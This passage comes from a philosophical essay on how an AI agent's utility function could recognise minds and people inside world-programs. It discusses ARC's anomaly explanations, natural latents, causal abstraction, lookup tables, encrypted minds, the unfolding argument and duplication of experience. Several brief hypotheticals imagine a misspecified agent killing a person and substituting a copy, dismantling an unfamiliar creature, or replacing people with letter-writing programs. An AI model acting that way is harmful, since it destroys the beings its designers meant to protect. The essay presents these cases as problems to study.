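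But the variables are part of the person's model, and the model may be wrong. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, for example, although there are no ghosts. An AI that plans with the person's model will make the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth asks which variables in another model, if any, correspond to the person's, and what "correspond" means. He is somewhat hopeful because learning about one tree tells us about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern.

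The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, looks for such variables by asking what explains a correlation. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Paul Christiano, 2022) gives an example in which scientists observe the Game of Life without knowing its rules. Unlike Kosoy's glider maximizer, which started with a definition of a glider, these scientists have only two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal and each report whether one cell is on.

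A glider moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, which is a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that reproduces the readings. Without their knowing it, the model works by simulating a grid. ARC's approach then has three stages:

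1. Find an argument about the model's workings that explains the correlation. If we treat all the cells as independent, we predict no correlation. Suppose we add that a glider has about a 0.004% chance of being at a given place in the starting grid, that its path is probably clear, and that it would then pass A and B. We now predict the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is much closer.
2. When both sensors fire in a new case, check whether the steps of the argument hold there, that is, whether a glider appeared and had a clear path.
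3. Look for an argument that explains nearly all of the original correlation, say 99.9%, without covering the new case. If there is one, flag the case as possibly not a glider. This catches rare causes, such as a different pattern that grows until it reaches both sensors.

The approach doesn't require anyone to recognise the glider's five cells, so it might work in models too complicated for anyone to read. But it would also flag a glider that came from an unusual source, such as a glider gun, a pattern that produces one glider after another. Christiano hopes to avoid this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, but isn't sure it will work.

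Christiano applies the same reasoning to strawberries, whose colour, shape, seeds and flavour go together. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field counts, because its properties go together for the usual reasons. An atom-for-atom replica doesn't count, because a copying machine explains its properties. He first thought that excluding the replica was a flaw but now thinks it is right. If he asks an AI to move him somewhere, he doesn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination.

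This makes imitations hard to pass off, because even an imitation that looks perfect has a different cause. But the test is severe when applied to other world-programs. If "person" refers to whatever normally produces the signs of people here, then creatures who evolved on another planet are not people, even if they talk and suffer as we do. Christiano's reason for rejecting copies also doesn't apply there, because he objects to the death of the original, and a copy can exist in another world without anyone dying.

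### Variables that two models must share

Christiano's scientists search inside one model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that one of its variables has a counterpart in another agent's model, without knowing what that model is.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each of them uses a latent variable to explain how the two are related. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

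- Mediation: for anyone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable satisfies mediation, a natural latent of Alice's is always a function of it. Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's variable consists of such information. They also prove that nothing weaker gives this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable is therefore certain to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

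Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and once we know it, knowing the details of one chunk barely helps us predict the details of a distant one. So anyone who models the gas well must have a variable from which we can work out the temperature, whatever they call it.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The majority side is nearly always the same in both batches, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's exact bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first batch.

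Feelings may be harder to read than temperature. Suppose someone is happy or sad with equal probability, their face always shows which, and their voice misleads us 10% of the time. The voice leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the feeling. The theorem allows twice that, 0.94 bits, in a translation of a variable that contains only 1 bit, so it guarantees almost nothing. If someone hides their pain completely, or forgets a brief pain at once, there may be no second source from which to infer it. A translation could still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

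The larger limitation for Dai's agent is that the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions. Alice and Bob are modeling the same world, while the programs on the agent's list describe different worlds. The theorem can help the agent translate "pain" from our model of this world into a better model of the same world, but it doesn't apply to a world with other laws, where the agent's predictions would be different.

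### Any algorithm in any network

A search for counterparts can also succeed too easily. Many researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network follows a particular algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns this method into a general account of implementation. We may first re-encode the system's variables, as long as we lose no information. We then group the new variables so that each group stands for one variable of the algorithm. The system implements the algorithm if changing a group has the same effect as changing the variable it stands for. Whether a system counts as implementing an algorithm therefore depends on which re-encodings we choose to permit.

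Geiger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with four inputs. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then whether those two answers agree. A circuit computes the first answer and the final answer but never stores the second answer separately. Since the second answer follows from the other two, a re-encoding can recover it. This resembles the program that stored x in one cell and, in another, whether x and y differ. They ask whether we would really want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

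Banning re-encodings would exclude too much. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the two answers. They found a match after rotating the space of a layer's possible states, which is a linear re-encoding. Most researchers in the field allow only linear re-encodings.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They make some further assumptions, which they think are mostly reasonable in practice:

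- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer of the network.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

They then tested how easily a computer can learn such re-encodings. They replaced part of the network's state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and measured how often the network then gave the output that the algorithm predicts. On the four-input task, linear re-encodings did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, while non-linear ones did almost perfectly in all three. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex re-encoding still scored over 80%. One algorithm stayed at around 50% under every kind of re-encoding, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited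 size of the re-encodings they used.

The experiments also used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this. Yet with non-linear re-encodings, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy.

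This repeats much of the triviality argument. Because every layer distinguishes every input, each layer is what Chalmers called an input memory, like the paper strip that lists every pulse. A re-encoding can compute the values of the algorithm's variables from this record. The match also holds when we intervene, whereas Putnam's covered only a single run. But the theorem compares only systems that already give the same outputs, much like Putnam's later argument about objects with the right inputs and outputs. The experiments go beyond the theorem here, since they include an untrained network, which doesn't solve the task at all.

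Restricting the re-encodings to linear ones helps. In the largest Pythia model, the score under linear re-encodings roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task, as we would want from a test of whether the model uses the algorithm. But Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored information in a clearly non-linear code. Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction intuitive but can't justify it formally. It is even harder to justify for a world-program, because "linear" has no meaning until someone chooses how to write the program's states as lists of numbers.

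We could also require a re-encoding to work in cases it wasn't built from. When Sutter and colleagues tested a re-encoding on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. This requirement also rules out the table that turns a clock into a parity machine, but it doesn't rule out a decoder that runs the algorithm on a record of the inputs.

### Minds for which we have no concept

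Suppose a world-program contains a creature the size of a galaxy. It has no body or face, and each of its thoughts takes a million years. It is often in a state partly like pain and partly like curiosity, since it retreats from whatever causes the state and then returns to it. Unlike the case of ghosts, where people have a concept that refers to nothing, there may be someone here to care about even though no human concept fits.

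De Blanc's method would translate the creature's state into a mixture of human states, perhaps 40% pain and 60% curiosity. The percentages would depend on how well each model predicts the other, which has no clear connection to how bad the state is. Under ARC's test, the creature wouldn't count as a person, because nothing that explains the signs of people on Earth applies to it. The theorem about natural latents requires two models of the creature, and people don't have a model of it. Oesterheld's formula would do better, since the only human concept it relies on is wanting. But if the creature keeps retreating and returning, the formula might assign it no consistent goal, which would imply that nothing matters to the creature.

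A defender of the view can reply that we extend our concepts when we meet something new. Arbital's entry gives the example of chimpanzees. Once we think of minds as having parts, we can see that chimpanzees share some of ours, such as the ability to plan and feel empathy, but have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. We could know all these facts and still have to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense of someone we should care about a great deal. Similarly, a diamond maximiser that learned about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Any new definition in terms of parts settles such cases, whether or not its author has thought about them.

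So the agent needs a rule for extending concepts. If it applies "person" only to clear cases, it may take the galaxy-sized creature apart for materials. If it applies the word to whatever is most similar to a person, it needs a way to measure similarity between minds in different kinds of world. The theories of implementation were trying to provide something like this measure, and the appeal of starting from human concepts was that we could do without those theories.

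The agent could also ask people, but it would have to find them first. Arbital points out that this can raise the same problem again, if the agent's definition of a person mentions carbon atoms and its new physics has only quantum fields. In our own world, ordinary learning could probably solve that, and people could then study the creature before they decided. But for a program with no people in it, the agent would have to predict what we would decide about a creature that nobody will ever meet. Our answer might depend on how the creature was described, since a description of its chemistry and a description of its computations could lead the same people to opposite conclusions.

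## Whether programs with the same outputs can differ in value

The criteria so far require looking inside a program, but for different things. A criterion based only on output would be simpler, but "the same output" can mean either that two whole worlds give the agent the same observations or that two components of a world compute the same function, returning the same output for every input.

### Letters from a town

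Suppose that W1 simulates a distant town in full, and that the agent's only contact with the town is by letter. W2 is the same except that it replaces the town with a program that writes the letters the inhabitants would have written, including their replies to the agent. Assume also that the agent can't visit, since W2 would then have to produce a town for it to see. W1 and W2 are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning that no evidence the agent receives will ever distinguish them.

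The agent can send medicine at a cost of 1 unit. In W1, the medicine saves lives worth 1,000 units, and letters of thanks arrive in both worlds. Let p be the probability of W1, and let m be the degree to which the letter writer implements the inhabitants. The expected benefit is then

1,000 × (p + (1 − p) × m).

If p is 0.0005 and m is 0, the benefit is 0.5 and the medicine isn't worth sending. If m is 0.01, the benefit is about 10.5 and the agent should send it. An agent that cared only about its observations wouldn't send the medicine unless it enjoyed being thanked.

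The prior determines p. The universal prior probably favours W1, since W2 needs the same laws of physics plus instructions for where they stop and how to write letters. If those instructions take 60 bits, W1 gets 2^60 times the weight of W2. A speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run, could reverse this. If it divides each program's weight by its number of steps, and W1 takes 2^80 times as many steps as W2, then W2 gets 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of W1. If both worlds exist, as Tegmark's hypothesis implies, the agent is not uncertain about which one is real, and these weights express how much it cares about each world.

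W2 also has to produce the letters. It could store them, but ten letters of 1,000 bits each would add 10,000 bits to the program, and it would need a stored reply to everything the agent might write. It could instead generate them by running the inhabitants, but then W2 would contain the inhabitants too. W2 is a serious rival only if a compact letter writer can produce the letters without containing anyone, so comparing the two worlds requires comparing the letter writer with the inhabitants it replaces.

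### A prime tester that prints zero

Chalmers describes two machines that always output 0. One does nothing else. The other exhaustively calculates whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way.

Suppose one program prints 0, and another simulates someone in agony for an hour and then prints 0. It is hard to believe that running the second is no worse than running the first, yet that follows if only outputs matter.

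A zero-printer with an input memory and a dial implements the prime tester as a finite-state automaton, so that description doesn't distinguish the two machines. Requiring that a machine's internal states affect what it does could disqualify the real tester, because its calculation has no effect on its output either. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts works better, because nothing in the zero-printer divides the number and compares remainders.

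Chalmers also gives a more general argument that such differences don't matter, at least if minds are finite-state automata:

1. Any two finite-state automata with the same outputs for the same inputs both implement a simpler automaton that also has those outputs. Here, it is an automaton with one state that always outputs 0.
2. Suppose a system's behaviour can be explained by either of two automata, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one. It is plausible that the system's mental properties come from the simpler one, and that the rest is irrelevant detail.
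3. It follows that any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties.

He concludes that anyone who rejects the third claim must either reject the second or deny that minds are automata of this kind. The agony machine is a reason to reject the second claim, because the agony is among the details that would be irrelevant if that claim were true.

Kosoy and Appel's theory distinguishes the machines by their memories. The tester stores the answer for a moment before it outputs 0, so its world's history depends on whether the number is prime, unlike the zero-printer's. But if the agent already knows the answer, the theory implies that both worlds run the test. A limited decoder can still distinguish the machines in that case, because it can read the remainders from the tester's memory but would have to do the divisions itself to find them in the zero-printer.

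### A giant lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a robot that converses like a person by searching an enormous list of suitable replies. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) explain in *When philosophical nuance matters* that Block used this example to argue that intelligence depends on how a system processes information. Two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though one of them might not be intelligent at all.

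The list has to be large. If questions are 100 characters long and there are 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10^148 possible first questions. julianrdcosta argues in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that even a civilisation with a galaxy's resources could not build a true lookup table of the required size. This is a fair objection to a theory about physical minds that relies on such tables, but a world-program doesn't have to fit inside our universe. A short program can fill a table by running a mind on every possible series of inputs up to some length.

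Filling the table in this way may matter much more than using it. The program runs the person through every conversation they could have, including those in which someone torments them. If these runs count as experience, the world contains a vast amount of it before anyone consults the table. If random bits had happened to produce the same entries instead, nobody would have experienced anything. The finished tables are identical, so the utility function has to depend on how each one was produced. Dai's can, because its input is the whole execution history.

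Kosoy and Appel's theory makes the same distinction, just as it distinguishes an accurate film from a random one that happens to match. Under this theory, if the table's entries came from the mind's outputs, the world runs the mind on every series of inputs in the table, including those nobody looks up.

Other criteria apply to the lookup itself. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) takes the table as a prime example of a system with minimal potential for consciousness. The table goes from input to output in one step, so it has almost no inner workings for a theory to apply to. It also fails the test of separate parts, since one search replaces all the interactions between the parts of a brain. A limited decoder can't reconstruct a person's thoughts from their replies. If the table lists the thoughts next to the replies, the decoder can read them, but only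 as a recording.

### Programs that skip steps

Computers often skip some of the steps that a program's text describes. A compiler translates the program into a faster form and may remove calculations that don't affect the output. A good enough compiler would turn the prime tester into the zero-printer. It might also turn W1 into W2 if it had to preserve only the letters.

A program can also save time by caching results and reusing them. We could speed up the parity machine with a table that records whether each of the sixteen possible groups of four pulses changes the state. The group 1, 0, 1, 1 takes the machine directly from A to B, and the three states in between never occur. For 1,000 pulses, the program makes 250 lookups instead of 1,000 steps, and its state matches the original's after every fourth pulse.

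By Chalmers's criterion, this program implements a machine that reads pulses in groups of four, but not the machine that reads them one at a time. How much this matters depends on V. Hardly anyone would mind skipping three out of four steps if each represents a millionth of a second of brain activity, but if each represents an hour, most of a life is missing. V must therefore specify the level of detail at which it describes a mind, and no theory of implementation can settle what that level should be.

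HashLife, a method for running the Game of Life, stores what a block of cells turns into some steps later and looks up the answer when the same block appears again. If someone in the grid lives through the same hour twice in identical surroundings, HashLife can calculate the hour once and look it up the second time. If experience requires each state to produce the next, the second hour contains none. Kanai and Ma require the parts that support a system's counterfactuals to play a causal role in what the system actually does, and the earlier calculation plays no such role in the second hour. Under Kosoy and Appel's theory, the lookup makes no difference, because the stored result still depends on the calculation and a second identical run would have added nothing.

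An ordinary Game of Life program would calculate both hours, but the person in the grid could not tell the difference. If the designer thinks the person's life is the same either way, U has to evaluate the grid instead of the program's memory. The designer then needs a way to decode HashLife's stored blocks into the grid.

### A mind under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. We can do this with the parity machine by writing A as 0 and B as 1, then adding a secret random bit to each state and each pulse. The sum of two 1s counts as 0. Suppose the secret bit for the starting state is 1 and those for the four pulses are 0, 1, 1, 0. The computer receives the pulses 1, 0, 1, 1 as 1, 1, 0, 1 and flips its stored bit whenever it receives a 1:

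| | Start | Pulse 1 | Pulse 2 | Pulse 3 | Pulse 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of the secret bits so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True state | 0 (A) | 1 (B) | 1 (B) | 0 (A) | 1 (B) |

Adding the first two rows gives the third. Without the secret bits, the stored bits look random.

This method handles only addition. Fully homomorphic encryption also handles multiplication, and the two together are enough for any computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, explains how to apply it to a brain simulation. We write the simulation as a circuit of logic gates, convert the gates to additions and multiplications, and replace these with their encrypted versions. Someone else could then run a year of the simulation without being able to read any of it.

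Taylor (2025), in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that such a mind would probably be conscious even if nobody had the key:

1. A digital computer can be conscious.
2. Encrypting the computation doesn't change this if the key is nearby, because the encryption is just another layer of software. Otherwise, a company could encrypt its simulated workers and receive their finished work without anyone having experienced doing it.
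3. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference, so we can move it a light year away in small steps.
4. Destroying the key at that distance makes no difference either, because a mind here can't depend on an event so far away.

The encrypted mind might then know things that nobody could efficiently work out from the complete physical state of the universe. Taylor sees three possibilities. Minds may contain facts that nobody could efficiently work out even from all of reality, reality may have more computing power than physics does, or reality may contain information that physics leaves out. A commenter replies that a physical state can determine an experience even if nobody can efficiently calculate the experience from that state, as may already be true of how a rainbow looks. This seems a good reply to the claim that the mind goes beyond physics, but the agent still can't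 find the mind.

The parity example shows that the fourth step depends on the type of encryption. If we delete the secret bits, the stored bits are consistent with all sixteen possible runs that start in A, and nothing in the computer's present state determines which one took place. In the schemes that people would use for a mind, the encrypted data and the public key normally determine which run took place, and the secret is safe only because recovering it would take too much computation.

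Taylor therefore needs a scheme that no physically possible computer can break in polynomial time, the standard of efficiency that defines P. The usual candidates rely on problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard enough, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published new attacks that an internal Claude model had found on some of these problems. CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attacks need a quantum computer and apply to certain structured lattices. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). For a structure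 of size n, the new attack takes about n^(c log n) steps for some constant c. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of steps from 2^100 to 2^121, whereas 2^n would rise from 2^1024 to 2^2048.

The attack still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't refute Taylor's assumption, though it greatly reduces the margin for these lattices. Many practical homomorphic encryption schemes use structured lattices, but slower ones use unstructured lattices. CIRG reports no better attack on unstructured lattices and regards Anthropic's other results as evidence for their security. It also mentions other attacks on structured lattices, which need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time.

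The published results may be incomplete. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said in a December 5 statement that they had found other, unrelated weaknesses. As of that date, no one was publicly known to have broken encryption that is used in practice.

Dai's agent needs these assumptions less than Taylor does. The agent can look up the key in the execution history if anyone in the world ever generated it. If the mind was encrypted from the program's first step, the history may not contain a key, but a short decoder can try every possible key until one gives a sensible result. A criterion that counts only the decoder's length gives the mind nearly its usual weight, while one that limits the decoder's computation gives it almost none.

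The encrypted mind also passes Chalmers's test if decodings may use the key. Each encrypted bit has its own place in memory, and if we replaced one with an encryption of the opposite value, the rest of the computation would respond correctly. Someone who counts only behaviour gets a stranger result, because the mind behaves like a person while somebody has the key and like random noise after the key is lost.

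Here are the verdicts on all four cases. The last column assumes that the key is lost and not on record.

| What has to match | Zero-printer as prime tester | Lookup table as person | Cached run as full run | Encrypted mind as mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the outputs are unreadable |
| Causal organization, in separate parts | No, it has no parts that divide | No, one search replaces the parts | Only for the steps that remain | Yes, the encrypted parts interact correctly |
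| States that a limited decoder can read | No, the decoder would do the test | No, the thoughts are missing | Only if filling the gaps is easy | No, decryption takes too long |
| Dependence on the computation's result | No, unless the agent knows the answer | Yes, if the entries came from the mind | Yes | Yes |
| The usual cause of the signs that people recognise | No, there is no sign to explain | No, the replies have another cause | Doubtful for reused results | Perhaps, but nobody could check |

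Two views don't fit in the table. One is that implementation depends on an observer, in which case there is no verdict until someone chooses an interpretation. The other is integrated information theory, where the verdict depends on the hardware and so is much the same for any program that an ordinary computer runs.

### Unfolding a network

The four cases compare programs, while *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) compares networks of neurons, natural or artificial. It criticizes any theory that makes experience depend on how a network's parts affect one another, regardless of what the network does. Examples include integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that we see something consciously only when later stages of visual processing feed back into earlier ones.

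A recurrent network contains loops, while signals in a feedforward network go only one way. A parity machine can be a single gate whose output returns to it as an input. To unfold it, we build a row of gates, one for each pulse, and pass the state along the row. Four pulses need four gates, and 1,000 pulses need 1,000. There are also general theorems that a feedforward network can approximate whatever a recurrent one does, as closely as we like, although it usually needs many more neurons. The argument has four premises:

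1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on what people report.
2. Every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent with the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two unless it looks inside them.
4. We can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain's role is what we want to explain.

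Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories requiring feedback loops for consciousness are either false or outside science. Their argument uses an unfolded system, which produces the same outputs without loops. A theory that allows this system to be conscious was wrong to require loops, and if the theory denies that the system is conscious, no experiment can support the denial.

Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person still says that the rain sounds like music. Yet according to these theories, the person's experience of sound has changed or disappeared. They also describe how to add a recurrent network to a feedforward one and then cancel its effect on the output. With the right addition, we could build a system that reports seeing a cat while,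 according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham.

Supporters of integrated information theory had already accepted part of this. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch wrote that a feedforward system that behaved exactly like a human would be a "perfect" zombie, with no experience.

Usher and colleagues reply that the argument would rule out too much, because it implies that no theory that explains consciousness by an algorithm could be scientific. Many algorithms can compute any given function, since we can always add 5 to the input, subtract it again and continue as before. One theory the argument would rule out is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other processes. Doerig and colleagues had considered this theory safe because a feedforward network can also make information widely available,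 but a lookup table gives the same outputs without doing so.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answer that if we define the workspace by its function, then the lookup table has one too. Usher and colleagues object that the table and the workspace are different algorithms, and that if this difference doesn't matter, only behaviour does. I think Usher and colleagues are right, because an account of the workspace that includes the table no longer describes how information travels inside the system.

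Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) give a better reply to integrated information theory in particular, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. If experience can change without affecting what anyone says, we can't trust reports of experience, which the theory's axioms rely on.

The second premise is also open to doubt. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that unfolded networks tend to stop matching the originals when someone intervenes in them. If the looped parity machine's single gate sticks at 0, every later state is A, whereas if one gate in the unfolded row sticks at 0, the gates after it still respond to their pulses. Doerig and colleagues count electrodes and magnetic stimulation as inputs, but a substitute will respond correctly only to the interventions its builder allowed for.

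The unfolded parity machine still goes through A, B, B, A, B, and each gate responds to the state before it. Someone who requires each state to produce the next can therefore accept this machine and still reject a lookup table. But a feedforward network with a single wide layer can also reproduce the outputs, and it may have no states corresponding to the intermediate steps.

### Hoel's dilemma

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies similar reasoning to programs. Suppose that a program N computes a function f, and let K(f) be the shortest program that computes f. A theory of consciousness has two options:

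- It can make different predictions for N and K(f). If we swap the programs, the prediction changes but all the reports stay the same. Hoel counts this as falsifying the theory.
- It can always make the same prediction for both. Then the details of N don't matter, and the prediction depends only on f. But f also determines the reports, so no report could ever contradict the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

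Hoel then argues that only a few substitutions are needed to get from a large language model to a network with one wide layer, and from there to a lookup table. Any property that the model has and the table lacks can vary without changing the outputs, so a theory that relied on it would fail under the first option. Hoel concludes that today's basic language models are not conscious. The argument may not apply to humans because they keep learning, and a fixed network can't be substituted for one that changes as it learns.

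The conclusion also requires the assumption that trivial theories are false, as Hoel acknowledges. Without it, the argument shows only that no informative theory could imply that these models are conscious. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab objects that Hoel has to assume that two major positions are false: illusionism (the view that experience as we usually conceive of it is an illusion) and interactionist dualism (the view that a non-physical mind affects the body). The exception for learning also looks doubtful if we allow arbitrarily large tables. Block's table can have an entry for each possible history of a system since it began, which would seem to reproduce a learner's outputs too, at least over a finite life.

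The dilemma is less of a problem for a utility function, because it doesn't predict anything. An agent can prefer W1 to W2 without believing that any letter would be different. Someone who thinks there is a fact about which components have experiences has more reason to worry, because they will never be able to learn it from the outputs.

### What could change someone's mind

One reason to count only behaviour is that if the person with the implant says that music sounds just as it did, it seems presumptuous to tell them that they hear nothing. Another is that an agent that counted only behaviour would not have to interpret inner states. But such an agent would be willing to replace the town with the letter writer, and it would see no harm in the machine that simulates agony and outputs 0.

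Anyone who says that only outputs matter also has to decide what counts as behaviour. Some people can't move or speak but are fully conscious. Chalmers considers someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and suggests that we treat stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input, and treat outputs similarly. But we could keep moving the boundary inwards until it surrounds each neuron. Two brains would then have the same outputs only if all their neurons responded alike, which is a claim about causal organization. A world-program doesn't mark where a person ends and behaviour begins, so whether two programs count as having the same value depends largely on where we draw that boundary.

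Reports can't settle the dispute, even if you have the implant fitted in your own brain. If you noticed a change, you would presumably mention it, and then the implant would not have the same outputs as the part it replaced. If you noticed a change but this could not affect anything you said or did, nobody else could find out.

Experiments on ordinary brains can provide some evidence. Usher and colleagues suggest disrupting feedback in one brain area with magnetic pulses, then asking volunteers whether their experience changes, or trying it on ourselves. They also point out that the cerebellum, which is largely feedforward, has no particular role in human consciousness. Such findings could make it more likely that human consciousness needs feedback. But disrupting feedback usually also changes what a brain area does, so we couldn't learn from the result whether feedback loops matter apart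 from their function.

Examples will probably influence most people's views more than experiments will. Someone who thinks only behaviour matters may change their mind after considering the agony machine, and someone who thinks loops are essential may do so after considering the implant. A person can accept both examples by holding that what matters is how a system processes information, at some level of detail between its outputs and its wiring.

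A mathematical result could also make the choice less important. Suppose someone proved that any reasonably short and fast program for writing the town's letters must go through states in which a limited decoder could find the inhabitants' thoughts. The agent could then ignore programs that write the letters without such thoughts in most of its decisions, whichever view it held. If someone instead found a small, fast program that wrote the letters with nothing like a thought inside it, an agent could replace people using little computation, and its designer would have to decide whether replacing them was a loss.

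## How copies and degrees of implementation count

So far, m(c, P) has ranged from 0, when P doesn't implement c, to 1, when P implements it fully. But a world-program might also run the same mind twice. Suppose two computers in P each simulate the same person in the same surroundings, and the two runs stay in step for the person's whole life. We have to decide whether m is 1, 2, or something in between.

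### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) names two views about identical brains: Duplication, that they have two experiences, and Unification, that they share one. The difference affects what we should do. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain. Torturing someone would also add none if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere.

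Such a copy probably exists if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, because chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nothing we did could then add any pain or pleasure. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that our actions affect what experiences there are, so he accepts Duplication. Dai's agent faces the same problem under Tegmark's hypothesis, the default setting Dai recommends. If every program runs, every possible experience already exists, and Unification gives the agent no reason to prefer any output.

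Bruno Marchal, in a mailing-list reply, calls this argument "wishful thinking". He says that ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others, even if they all occur. Someone could then keep Unification by weighting each experience instead of counting it once. But if a second copy of a brain in pain raises the weight of the pain, we have the same reason as before not to make the copy.

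Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine evidence from measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers get 3.1 by mistake, and if the true temperature were 3.1, some would get 2.7 by mistake. Our reading is evidence for 2.7 because many more observers would get that reading if 2.7 were correct. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once whichever temperature is correct, so our reading is not evidence for either.

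Arnold Zuboff is the only defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small parts between them, one at a time, until the brains have exchanged all their matter. Zuboff argues that if you are one of these brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that whatever this shows about who you are, there are two lumps of brain matter throughout, each with its own experience.

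### Splitting a computer

If copying a mind creates a second experience, we can ask when the second one begins. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind, and splits it in four steps:

1. Signals pass along each wire as usual.
2. We imagine a plane along the length of each wire, placed so that no current crosses it.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation where the plane is.
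4. We cut through the insulation and move the halves apart, adjusting the power so that each half has the original current and voltage.

If we do the same to the memory and the logic gates, we end up with two computers. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins at step 3, when we add the insulation. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only separates systems that already work independently. Before step 3, no current was crossing the plane, but if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. The insulation removes this counterfactual dependence.

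This conclusion conflicts with Maudlin's claim that idle parts make no difference to experience. The insulation is idle because it blocks no current that would otherwise have flowed, like the metal that hangs between Klara's gears without touching them. Someone who accepts both Maudlin's claim and Duplication could say the second experience appears at step 4, when the total current increases. But then a computer with thicker wires might contain more experience than an ordinary one running the same program.

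Bostrom next makes step 3 gradual, for example by insulating one component at a time. Doubling a single gate whose outputs merge again adds no experience, because a gate is too simple to have any. Once the separate stretches of circuit are long enough to support fragments of experience, those fragments exist twice. We can apply this to a program that keeps three copies of every bit and corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If the program makes corrections at every step, it contains one mind. If it runs three simulations and compares them once a day, it contains three days of experience for each simulated day, so an agent that wanted more happiness could get it by checking for errors less often.

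The other way is to put weak insulation everywhere and slowly strengthen it. Bostrom treats weak insulation as a device that lets each signal through with some probability. By luck, it might block every signal for a whole run, and then the two halves would act independently although nothing guaranteed that they would. To decide whether luck is enough, Bostrom considers a single computer with unreliable parts that happens to go through exactly the right states:

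- If each part has a reliable core that a random device could have disabled but didn't, the computer implements the program.
- If the device did disable some cores, and their random outputs happened to be correct, the computer only mimics the program.
- If each part simply has a 99% chance of giving the correct output, neither description fits.

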